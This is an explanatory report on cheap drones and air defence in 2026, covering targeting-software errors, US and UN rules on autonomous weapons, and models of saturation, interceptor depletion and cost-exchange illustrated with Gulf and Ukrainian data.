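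Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so those percentages are probably out of date. But software still makes more of these errors on pictures unlike its training data, and an enemy can produce such pictures on purpose. Russia laid car tyres across the wings of its parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

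The 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as quoted by FAS, also lists these causes of failure: human error, problems in how operators and machines interact, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and cyber attacks. Unlike a tired pilot's mistake with one drone, several of these can affect every weapon of one type at once. A fault in shared software, for example, could send a thousand missiles after the same wrong object.

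The size of the search area matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose a program recognises 90% of missile launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. At a known site with one launcher and ten other vehicles, it averages 0.9 correct detections and 0.1 false ones, so 90% of its detections are right. In a district with five launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, it averages 4.5 correct detections and 10 false ones, so more than two thirds are wrong. Software that is reliable enough to confirm a chosen target can therefore be far too unreliable to search for one.

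More varied training images would reduce these errors, and Ukraine has more combat images than any other country except perhaps Russia. In March 2026 it decided to open its battlefield data to allies for training AI. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the collection included millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The data should help most with the targets that Ukrainian drones usually film, such as vehicles and trenches near the front line. It will help less with a missile meant to recognise a Chinese warship at sea, because few of the images can show anything similar. The Air Force's test suggests that a missile may make errors even with familiar objects if it sees them from a new angle.

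### Three weapons under the American definition

According to FAS, American policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A drone sent to fixed coordinates is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person selected the target. The Washington Times (2026) reports that LUCAS can finish its route under jamming and strike without human oversight, a capability that worried some senators. Most cruise missiles can do the same. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University who helped write the current policy, told the newspaper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system". She is right if the public descriptions of LUCAS are complete. Outsiders cannot be sure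 that they are, because Major General Steve Marks, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would discuss LUCAS's use of AI only in a classified session.

Kahn also pointed out that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had autonomous modes for decades without attracting the same scrutiny. But in 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

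A drone that recognises a pre-approved target in its last seconds is usually semi-autonomous. The policy allows for homing weapons that find their target after launch, provided that crews use them so that the sensor will probably detect only the chosen target. A Barracuda-500 looking for a particular radar at a known site would qualify. A missile sent to hit any launcher in a 20 km square would be much closer to an autonomous weapon, even with identical software. Flight time also matters, because a slow drone may arrive five hours after its crew last had information about the site, and a different vehicle may be parked there by then.

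The classification of the third case, a group that divides up targets itself, depends on where the list of targets came from. If an operator approves ten targets and the software assigns the drones to them, the group is semi-autonomous. If the drones search an area and divide up whatever targets they find, the group is an autonomous weapon system, even if an operator could intervene. If they find the targets but wait for a person to approve each one, the group is semi-autonomous.

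LUCAS with Hivemind could apparently work in any of these ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of the rules for using them. An order or a software setting can therefore change a drone's classification without changing its appearance.

### Do large numbers force delegation to machines?

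Supporters of greater autonomy often argue that armed forces that launch cheap weapons by the thousand will have to let machines choose the targets, because there would be too few operators, jamming would cut their links, and events would move too fast for them.

The claimed shortage of operators is the weakest part of the argument. If an attacker launches 500 drones in a night and wants a person to control each one for its last ten minutes, that takes about 83 hours of work. Fourteen operators could do it if the drones arrived evenly over six hours, and about 170 could do it if they all arrived evenly over half an hour. Both numbers are small for an army that can build and launch 500 drones in a night. Drones sent to fixed coordinates need no operator in flight.

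When one person supervises a group of drones that attack together, there is little time to approve each strike. If ten drones reach their targets within one minute, the operator has an average of six seconds per strike, which is barely enough to look at the picture. An army that wanted more careful approval could assign more people than the planned one operator for every ten drones.

Lost communications are a much better reason to delegate decisions to the drones. According to The Washington Times, Senator Mike Rounds warned at the hearing on LUCAS that an enemy would soon learn to block a drone's radio control, and the jammers in Kyiv support his warning. A group that depends on a few satellite terminals can also lose contact when the drones carrying them are shot down. If two drones carry terminals and each has an independent 50% chance of being shot down, the operator will lose contact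 with the whole group a quarter of the time.

Software does not have to select the target when a drone loses its link. The drone can continue to a target that a person approved earlier, using recognition software to confirm it, or it can abandon the attack. These options reduce the attack's effectiveness only a little against a refinery or a bridge, but more against a moving target, which may be gone when the drone arrives.

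Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*, report that the US Army envisages using LUCAS drones against warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. At its listed speed, LUCAS needs just over four hours to fly its full range of 804 km. A ship sailing at 30 knots could travel 230 km in that time, so LUCAS would need either a working link for updates or enough autonomy to search for the ship. A Barracuda-500 would cover a similar distance in less than an hour, during which the ship could travel less than 60 km. A faster weapon therefore has less need for a link or autonomous search.

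Lack of time is a stronger argument for autonomy in defence than in attack, because defenders may have seconds to stop an incoming salvo, while attackers can choose most targets days ahead. It still applies to some extent in the last moments of an attack. If a sensor recognises a vehicle from 2 km away, an operator has 39 seconds to confirm it when the drone is flying at the Shahed's top speed, and less than eight with a Barracuda-500.

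An attacker comes under pressure to let machines choose targets when it must hit moving targets through heavy jamming, whether it has fifty missiles or five thousand. Large numbers alone do not force this choice. Russia's campaign, the largest so far, has relied mostly on fixed coordinates and human pilots.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated a 2012 policy. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not ban weapons without a human "in the loop", though people often say it does. Newdick writes that the US military demands a person in or on the loop for lethal action. That may describe current practice,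 but the directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

Most of the requirements in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons concern testing and approval. Weapons must work as intended in realistic conditions, stay within limits of time and area, and either end the engagement or seek new instructions if they cannot. Commanders and operators must use them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent case. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

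The directive also bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from selecting new targets by itself when it loses contact with its operator, as it might under jamming. If the Pentagon classes LUCAS with Hivemind as semi-autonomous, a group of the drones that loses its link may attack only targets that someone has already approved. The Pentagon would make that classification itself, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has revealed little about which weapons go through the review. Outsiders cannot check whether it has classed a weapon as semi-autonomous to avoid that review.

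These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring yearly reviews after that. The update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that it was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

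In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision of the directive could shorten testing and weaken human judgement, putting American and allied troops at risk. That concern is reasonable for a recognition program that reports 90% accuracy when it is right a quarter of the time, because only testing would reveal the gap. There is also a case for revision. CSIS wants the definition to cover all the software used from detection to attack, since a person who approves a target may be relying on a list that other software produced. Just Security prefers to keep the directive and tighten its definitions.

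Congress has not yet passed a law on the use of AI to kill, so the Pentagon can change its own rules. A Senate committee approved draft limits in 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The House version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. The Senate provisions are far from certain to become law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

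### The dispute with Anthropic

A separate dispute concerns whether an AI company can set its own limits on military use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

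A federal appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's influence over its models is a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

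This dispute is only loosely connected to LUCAS, although the Washington Times links the two. Nothing public suggests that Claude flies the drone, and small specialised programs can handle navigation and target recognition. General-purpose models are more likely to matter earlier, when planners sort intelligence and draw up lists of targets. A company's limits on how its software is used would have little effect on cheap drones if the Pentagon could buy similar software from another supplier. Shield AI has its own policy of leaving lethal decisions to a human, but its customer decides how to use the drones.

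### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty.

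According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. States will decide whether the instrument is to be binding only after it is drafted. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

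Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold is openly critical of the result, but his account of the text agrees with Jurist's.

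The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, disagreed and regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The mandate at least requires a text, which earlier rounds of discussion did not. But Russia and the United States can still veto the text in 2028, and neither has shown signs of changing its position.

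Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war assume a person is present who can tell a soldier from a civilian and judge whether the expected harm is excessive. They also fear that nobody would be accountable when software makes a mistake. General Marks came close to conceding the first point when he told senators that he was "not sure that the law of armed conflict has dealt with this issue". He concluded that the Pentagon should write the rules itself.

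Opponents reply that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, and that better recognition could spare some civilians. A drone that checks for its target and turns away if it finds none is safer for the people below than a jammed one that comes down at random. This is a good argument against banning recognition software but a poor one against limiting where and how long a weapon may search, because false detections increase with the area searched.

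A treaty restricting autonomous targeting would be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement would show whether a drone may select its own targets, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left. A treaty could still regulate how armed forces use these drones, as much of the law of war does for other weapons, but investigators would have to prove violations from wreckage, records and witnesses.

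*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives another reason for pessimism. It argues that if each state gains by building a weapon whatever its rivals do, all of them will build it, even when they would all prefer restraint. Its example is the rapid growth of drone production in the Russia–Ukraine war despite international talks on weapons. This growth shows how strong the pressure to build is in wartime, but not that an agreement would fail, because the talks had produced no rule for either side to break.

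Some campaigners now want to pursue the issue outside the convention. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking it "elsewhere". Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 potential backers, although Jurist describes some of them as only open to negotiations. One precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which supporters negotiated outside the convention after talks there disappointed them. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced their withdrawal in 2025 because they feared Russia.

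A treaty also would not cover most of today's cheap strike weapons. A Shahed flying to the coordinates of a power station is not an autonomous weapon under any of the main proposals. If its crew aims it at an apartment block, the attack is already illegal.

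## Why massed attacks strain air defences

Cheap weapons can defeat even an air defence that stops nine in ten of them. The attacker may send more weapons at once than the defence can engage, which is called saturation. The defence may lack magazine depth, meaning it has too few interceptors to keep firing as long as the attacks continue. Or the cost-exchange ratio (what the defender spends to stop one weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it) may be too high for the defender to afford to continue.

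Saturation, depletion and unfavourable cost can each occur without the others. A large salvo can overwhelm a battery that has a full store of cheap interceptors but few launchers. A battery that easily handles twenty drones a night may run out of interceptors in the third week of attacks. A rich state can stop every drone, keep plenty of missiles in reserve and still spend a hundred times as much as the attacker. The remedies also differ. More launchers and radars help against saturation, but they don't help a defence that has run out of missiles.

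### A model of saturation

Suppose that A weapons arrive together, the defence can engage at most D of them, and each engagement succeeds with probability q. The number that get through is

A − q × min(A, D)

where min(A, D) is the smaller of A and D. The table shows the results for a defence that can engage 80 weapons and stops 90% of those it engages.

| Weapons arriving | Engaged | Stopped | Getting through | Interception rate |
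|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 80 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| 200 | 80 | 72 | 128 | 36% |

In an attack of up to 80 weapons, a tenth get through. Every weapon beyond the first 80 gets through, so doubling the attack from 100 to 200 raises the number of hits from 28 to 128. With drones at $35,000 each, the cost per hit falls from $350,000 in an attack of 80 to about $55,000 in an attack of 200.

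More accurate interceptors barely help a saturated defence. If 200 weapons attack a defence that can engage only 80, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% reduces the number getting through from 128 to 121. Doubling the number it can engage to 160, with the success rate still at 90%, reduces the number getting through to 56.

Crews also have to decide how many interceptors to fire at each weapon. Suppose they have 160 ready to launch, each with a 70% chance of hitting. Firing two at each target raises the chance of hitting it to 91% but covers only 80 targets. If 80 weapons arrive, firing two at each lets about 7 through, while firing one at each lets 24 through. If 200 arrive, firing one per target is better, letting 88 through rather than about 127. Crews may not know how large the attack is when they open fire.

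### How long a stock lasts

The number of days an interceptor stock lasts equals its size divided by net daily use, which is the number fired minus the number delivered. If 80 drones arrive every night and crews fire two interceptors at each, they use 160 a night, so a stock of 1,600 lasts ten nights without deliveries. If the defence stops 90% of the drones, eight get through each night until the stock runs out. On the eleventh night, all 80 get through. The attacker has exhausted the stock with 800 drones costing $28 million, without saturating the defence.

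The interception rate in this example stays at 90% until the defence runs out of interceptors, so a high rate is not evidence that a defence can last.

The model leaves out many factors. In practice, D is a rate, because crews can reload if the weapons arrive over several hours. It is also local, because a battery in Dubai cannot protect Kuwait. Decoys use up engagements too. Defenders can ignore a drone heading for empty desert, and they can reduce A by destroying launchers. An attacker can reduce D by hitting radars. Debris from a successful interception can still kill people.

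The most important omission is that drones and ballistic missiles need different defences. A ballistic missile is a rocket that climbs high and falls on its target at several times the speed of sound, so only a few types of interceptor can stop it. But a helicopter gunner can shoot down a Shahed drone. Each kind of attack therefore needs separate values of A, D and q, and a separate stock of interceptors.

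### Iran's attacks on the Gulf states

The 2026 Iran war is an unusually good test because several Gulf governments published frequent counts. Iran began firing at these countries, and at American bases in them, on 28 February, hours after the United States and Israel attacked it. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts Iranian launches in the first four days at more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. After a week, drone launches had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile launches by 90%.

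The United Arab Emirates (UAE) faced the most attacks. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 1,422 drones detected there from 1 to 8 March, two thirds of all the drones in its data, along with 246 missiles. Iran varied the mix by country. Drones made up about 85% of the attacks on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but missiles made up 68% of those on Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the region.

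The table gives the UAE defence ministry's running totals. The 2 March totals are from Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, and the 29 March totals are from Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026).

| Total since 28 February | Drones | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 689 | 174 | 8 |
| 29 March | 1,914 | 414 | 15 |
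| 10 May | 2,265 | 551 | 29 |

The UAE faced an average of about 230 drones and 58 ballistic missiles a day over the first three days, then about 45 drones and nine ballistic missiles a day over the next four weeks.

By 2 March, the ministry said, its forces had intercepted 645 of the 689 drones (94%) and 161 of the 174 ballistic missiles (93%). The other 13 ballistic missiles fell into the sea. Iran does not seem to have saturated the country's defences in these opening days, since the interception rate was apparently not clearly lower than in the quieter weeks that followed. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives overall rates of 80% to 90% for the Gulf states that published them. *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted*, a summary by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) of its own report, gives a rate of over 90% for drones and missiles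 combined.

This evidence has gaps. The UAE stopped publishing interceptions after 9 March and has since given only the number of weapons its defences "dealt with". Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported the weapons they shot down but not the ones they missed, so nobody can calculate an interception rate for either country. No independent body has verified any of the figures, and it is unclear whether any of them include jammed drones, decoys or American interceptions.

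An attack can also saturate the defences at a single site without this showing in national totals. The opening barrage reportedly hit parts of the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. In Kuwait, air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile targets and shot them down, an error that becomes more likely when crews must identify many objects at once.

Iran's heaviest attacks were also brief. Russia has routinely launched as many as 700 drones and missiles a day at Ukraine. CSIS estimates that Iran reached that level for perhaps two or three days, and Iran divided its fire among several countries. The war is therefore good evidence that Gulf and American defences could cope with a short, intense attack, but weak evidence of how they would handle a long one at the same intensity.

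Much of the relief came from attacks on Iran itself. Israel said that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day. CSIS adds that strikes on Iranian leaders may have disrupted command, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining weapons. Drone launches fell somewhat less than missile launches, which fits JINSA's point that a crew can fire a Shahed from a rail on a pickup truck and drive away.

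### Damage despite high interception rates

Even with a 94% interception rate, the UAE did not stop 44 drones in three days. An attacker needs few hits if the targets are valuable and burn easily. QatarEnergy halted all liquefied natural gas production at Ras Laffan on 2 March after an Iranian drone attack. Later that month a drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi, and the national oil company shut a refinery there that can process 922,000 barrels a day. Horowitz and Kahn report that one drone attack killed six American service members and that Iran's drone barrages destroyed American radars.

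Ballistic missiles on their own did less visible economic damage than drones, but each carries a much larger warhead. One struck Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar, on 4 March. The UAE intercepted another, but its debris killed a man in Abu Dhabi. In some cases the damage from missiles and drones cannot be separated. Emirates Global Aluminium said that combined missile and drone attacks had badly damaged its Al Taweelah plant, and that restoring production could take a year.

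CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* concludes that the attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but failed to weaken American and allied operations.

### From the April ceasefire to December

The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but attacks continued at a lower rate. On 4 May the UAE reported 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and only four drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). In March, drones had outnumbered ballistic missiles by more than four to one.

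Fighting resumed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 8 July that they had attacked American sites in Bahrain and Kuwait with missiles and drones (Al-Monitor, *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes*, 2026). Later that month the United States suspended a two-week air campaign. Two days later, Saudi Arabia shot down drones aimed at its oil facilities and said that an Iran-backed militia had launched them from Iraq (Abdallah, Elwelly and Abouhassira, *Drones attack Iran's neighbours as Tehran appears to test Trump's latest pause*, 2026).

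The war had not properly ended by December. Pavithran's *UAE Defence Ministry* reports that two Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at shipping fell into the sea off the UAE in August. *Live updates*, by Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina, reports that Saudi Arabia intercepted a missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at Riyadh in early December. Talks between Washington and Tehran had stalled. The Gulf governments do not seem to have published running totals that would allow these months to be compared with March.

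### The $4 million Patriot and the $35,000 drone

Horowitz and Kahn compare a Patriot air-defence interceptor, which costs about $4 million, with the $35,000 drone it shoots down, a cost-exchange ratio of 114. Korte (2026), in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, makes the same comparison with a $50,000 drone, for a ratio of 80. Iran probably builds the Shahed for much less, which would make the ratio higher.

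The arithmetic is correct, but CSIS found that the Gulf states and the United States generally fired Patriots at ballistic and cruise missiles, not at drones. American forces rarely made exceptions, though CSIS thinks the Gulf states may have fired some Patriots at drones early in the war.

The quantities support this finding. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each of the 2,000 drones that Iran launched in the first four days would have taken nearly as many interceptors as the United States owned before the war. Horowitz and Kahn quote President Zelensky as saying that the Middle East had used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022. Iran's ballistic missiles alone could explain that, because firing two interceptors at each of the first 500 would take 1,000, and CSIS says that Ukraine had received a little over 600 during its whole war.

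The Gulf states used helicopters, fighter aircraft and short-range ground defences against drones. The United States also had weapons designed for the job, such as the small Coyote and Roadrunner interceptors and APKWS, a laser-guided rocket. CSIS says there were too few of these, so pilots shot down drones with guns and air-to-air missiles, including the AIM-120, which costs about $1 million. The prices below for air-to-air missiles are from US budget documents, as reported by CSIS. The Patriot and Coyote prices are from Horowitz and Kahn.

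| Interceptor | Unit cost | Ratio to a $35,000 drone, one shot | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About $4 million | 114 | Ballistic and cruise missiles, rarely drones |
| AIM-120 | $1.03 million | 29 | Aircraft; also fired at drones |
| AIM-9X | $447,000 | 13 | Aircraft; a possible backup against drones |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | Drones |

Guns are much cheaper to use, but flying the aircraft also costs money. If a fighter costs an illustrative $25,000 an hour to operate and shoots down one drone an hour with its gun, the ratio of defence cost to drone cost is about 0.7, before counting the ammunition. If it patrols for five hours and shoots down only one drone, the ratio is 3.6, the same as for a Coyote.

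No government has published how many drones each weapon shot down, so the real average cost of shooting one down is unknown. If a quarter of the drones took one AIM-120 each and aircraft guns destroyed the rest at $25,000 apiece, the average would be about $276,000, or eight times what the drone cost. If Patriots replaced guns for 5% of the drones, the average would rise to $475,000 and the ratio to about 14. The true ratio was therefore probably far below 114 but still unfavourable to the defender, and it depends heavily on a small number of very expensive shots.

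JINSA says Iran's least expensive weapons are using up costly American and Israeli interceptors. That is plausible for air-to-air missiles, but CSIS's evidence suggests that ballistic missiles are the main reason Patriots are being used up.

### Interceptors used and interceptors left

American stocks of ballistic-missile interceptors fell sharply. Besides Patriot, these interceptors include THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), a ground-based system that intercepts missiles at greater heights, and the ship-launched SM-3. The table's Patriot and THAAD figures are CSIS's late-July estimates, as reported by Korte and by i24NEWS's *US has used "virtually all" long-range precision missiles in the Iran war* (2026). The SM-3 figures are calculated from the CSIS numbers in Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), which also gives a price of $28.7 million per missile.

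| Interceptor | Before the war | Remaining | Time needed to restore the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About 2,200 | 759–827 in late July | Three years or more |
| THAAD | 452 | 234–278 in late July | Three years or more |
| SM-3 | 410 | 160–280 at the April ceasefire | About two years |

The replacement times come from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* and run from the spring of 2026. The paper adds that the use of ship-launched missiles was close to the low estimate, so the number of SM-3s left is probably closer to 280.

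These are outside estimates, because the real inventories are secret. Army Times (2026) notes that the Pentagon has not confirmed the estimates. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reports an American official saying that they roughly matched estimated use. But Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cites a CNN report that American forces had used nearly 80% of the THAAD interceptors and half of the Patriots. Compared with CSIS's estimates, that would leave far fewer THAADs, about 90, and more Patriots.

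No newer detailed estimate seems to be public, but in September *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (Watkins, 2026) still warned of critical shortages.

The United States had used 55% of its Patriot interceptors by the April ceasefire, according to ABC News. From a stock of 2,200, that is about 1,210 in 39 days, or 31 a day. By the stock formula, the 759 to 827 left in July would last 24 to 27 days at the same pace. New production would hardly change this, because CSIS puts it at about 650 a year and half go to other countries, leaving the United States with less than one a day.

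The fighting was uneven, with Iran firing much of its arsenal in the first few days. Another barrage of that size would use up the remaining Patriots faster than the average rate, while fighting at the pace of the later weeks would use them up more slowly. Between April and late July, a period that included the renewed fighting, the stock fell by only about another 10% of its original size.

The Gulf states came closer to running out. JINSA estimates that during the first phase of the war Bahrain used up to 87% of its Patriot interceptors, the UAE and Kuwait about 75% each, and Qatar about 40%. If Bahrain used 87% in the 39 days before the ceasefire, the rest would have lasted about six days at the same average rate. Its defences were still stopping most of what Iran fired, as the model predicts for a defence with a shrinking magazine.

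The shortage of interceptors was therefore the most serious of the three kinds of failure in this war. Iran did not visibly saturate the defences of a whole country, and the United States could afford the bill. In July the Army gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriot interceptors. In its analysis of rebuilding the stocks, CSIS concludes that the constraint is now time rather than money. The Army asked for 3,203 Patriot interceptors in its 2027 budget, and the first of them should arrive in May 2029.

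### What an interceptor is worth

The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of the target. A defender who spends $1 million to stop a $35,000 drone has made a good decision if the drone would have destroyed a $50 million radar. On this view, the interceptor's price should be compared with the damage it prevents. CSIS accepts this argument for the AIM-120, judging it better to fire the missile than to let the drone through.

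The damage in the Gulf makes this objection convincing. At a refining margin of $5 a barrel, closing the Ruwais refinery for one day would cost $4.6 million, more than the price of a Patriot interceptor, even before counting repairs and any deaths. The ratio of 114 would therefore have been a poor reason not to fire.

However, comparing an interceptor's price with the damage it prevents works only if the defender can replace it at that price before needing it again. CSIS adds that firing AIM-120s at drones is "not a long-term solution", and the problem is worse for Patriots, because new orders take years to arrive. A crew that fires a Patriot today may lack one when a ballistic missile arrives next week, and CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles.

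Suppose a drone would do $5 million of damage and a Patriot interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping it. Firing prevents $4.5 million of damage on average, slightly more than the interceptor's price. But suppose the crew also expects a ballistic missile that would do $50 million of damage. One interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping the missile, and a second raises that to 91%. The second therefore prevents $10.5 million of damage on average, more than twice what it would prevent against the drone. If the crew has only two interceptors left, it should save both for the missile and either find another way to stop the drone or let it through.

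The value of an interceptor thus depends on how many remain and what else is coming. When stocks are plentiful, its value is close to its purchase price, and a defender should shoot at almost anything that threatens an expensive target. When stocks are low, its value can be many times that price. An AIM-120 fired from a fighter is a more reasonable choice against a drone than a Patriot because it is cheaper and because, according to CSIS, American stocks of air-to-air missiles are abundant.

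Drones can exploit this scarcity even if nobody fires a Patriot at them. A drone that destroys a radar can leave a battery unable to use its remaining interceptors. The radars that guide THAAD are particularly hard to replace, since the United States has received only 13 of them. Firing a Patriot at a drone heading for one of these radars may well be justified.

The shortage also affected wider military decisions. In April CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions to continue the war under any plausible scenario, and that the danger was running short in a later war with China. By July it thought that low stocks might force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. When Washington paused its air campaign that month, Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) mentioned reports that concern about dwindling munitions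 was holding back plans to escalate.

Mark Cancian, who helped write the CSIS estimates, said in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) that munitions were probably "an element of the decision", though not the only one. The concern covered long-range attack missiles as well as interceptors. He and a retired admiral thought the United States could still return to full-scale war with Iran if the president chose to, but Cancian expected low stocks to affect American decisions about using force for the next five years.

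## Whether cheap interceptors restore the balance

Ukraine has defended itself against massed drone attacks for four years, with far less money than the Gulf states. Its main defence against the propeller-driven Shahed is the interceptor drone, a small uncrewed aircraft that costs about $2,500 and destroys an incoming drone by ramming it or exploding beside it. These interceptors were working by May 2026, when Russia launched about 40% more drones than in October 2025 but about a third fewer got through. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which most of these interceptors are too slow to catch, and in October 2026 a quarter of its strike drones got past the defence.

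### Launches and interceptions since 2022

| Period | Drones launched | Share stopped | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2022 | 86 | 60% | Drones shot down |
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 97% | Includes decoys and jammed drones |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 81% | Includes decoys and jammed drones |
| May 2026 | About 7,500 | 91.5% | Includes decoys and jammed drones |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | Includes decoys and jammed drones |
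| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | Excludes decoys; apparently includes jammed drones |
| November 2026, nights only | 6,421 | 82% | Includes decoys and jammed drones |

All these figures rest on Ukrainian official reports. The 2022 claim appears in Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine* (2022). Anokhin compiled the 2025 figures for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives the rate for May 2026, and Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (2026) gives that month's launches and the July figures. The October count comes from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and the November tally comes from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

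Russia launched about 130 Shaheds per week before September 2024 and about 1,100 per week six months later, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Ukraine coped at first, but its interception rate fell during 2025, and 989 drones got through in October, the most in any month that year. The rate recovered to 87% in February 2026, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung attributes largely to interceptor drones. In May, about 640 of 7,500 drones got through. The rate fell again from June, as Russia began launching jet-powered drones in large numbers.

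### Why the counts differ

Research groups that start from the same Ukrainian reports can calculate very different hit rates. Jensen and Atalan's *Russia's Massed Strikes* (CSIS, September 2025) found that the share of Shaheds getting through had risen from under 10% to nearly 20%. For October 2025, Anokhin gives rates of 18.7% for all launches and 32.3% for strike drones. Anokhin and CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* agree on the number of launches, about 5,300.

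Anokhin's higher figure divides all 989 drones that got through by the 3,063 strike drones, which assumes that no decoys got through. If decoys evade the defence as often as strike drones do, 18.7% of strike drones got through. The true rate is therefore probably between the two figures. Both institutes agree that Russia's drones became roughly twice as likely to get through as in 2022–2024, when about 90% failed, according to CSIS.

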